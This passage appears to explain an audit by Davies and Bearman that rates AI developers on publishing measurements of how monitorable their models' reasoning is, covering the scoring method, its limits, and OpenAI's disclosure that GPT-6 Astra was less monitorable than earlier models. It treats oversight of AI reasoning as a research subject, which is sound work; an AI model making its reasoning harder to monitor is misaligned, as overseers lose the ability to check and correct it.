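A developer gets a full rating for publishing the measurement, even if the result is poor. Outsiders usually can't check the result, because developers run most of the tests privately and rerunning them requires the raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman therefore treat access as a condition for verifying everything else in the table.

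Davies and Bearman chose the audit's five measures from 21 candidates by scoring each from 1 to 5 on qualities such as informativeness and ease of verification. They defined only the lowest and highest scores. One author assigned the scores, another reviewed them, and about ten outside researchers commented on the results. Davies and Bearman describe the rankings as indicative. The weaknesses of this scoring method affect the ratings of the three developers less, because those ratings depend mainly on what each company has published.

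Publishing a bad result doesn't oblige a company to act on it. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its earlier models, drew considerable criticism, and released the model anyway. But customers and regulators at least learned of the decline from the company's system card. Davies and Bearman recommend that evaluators with access inside the companies, or an independent verification body, repeat the audit using the records behind the published figures.
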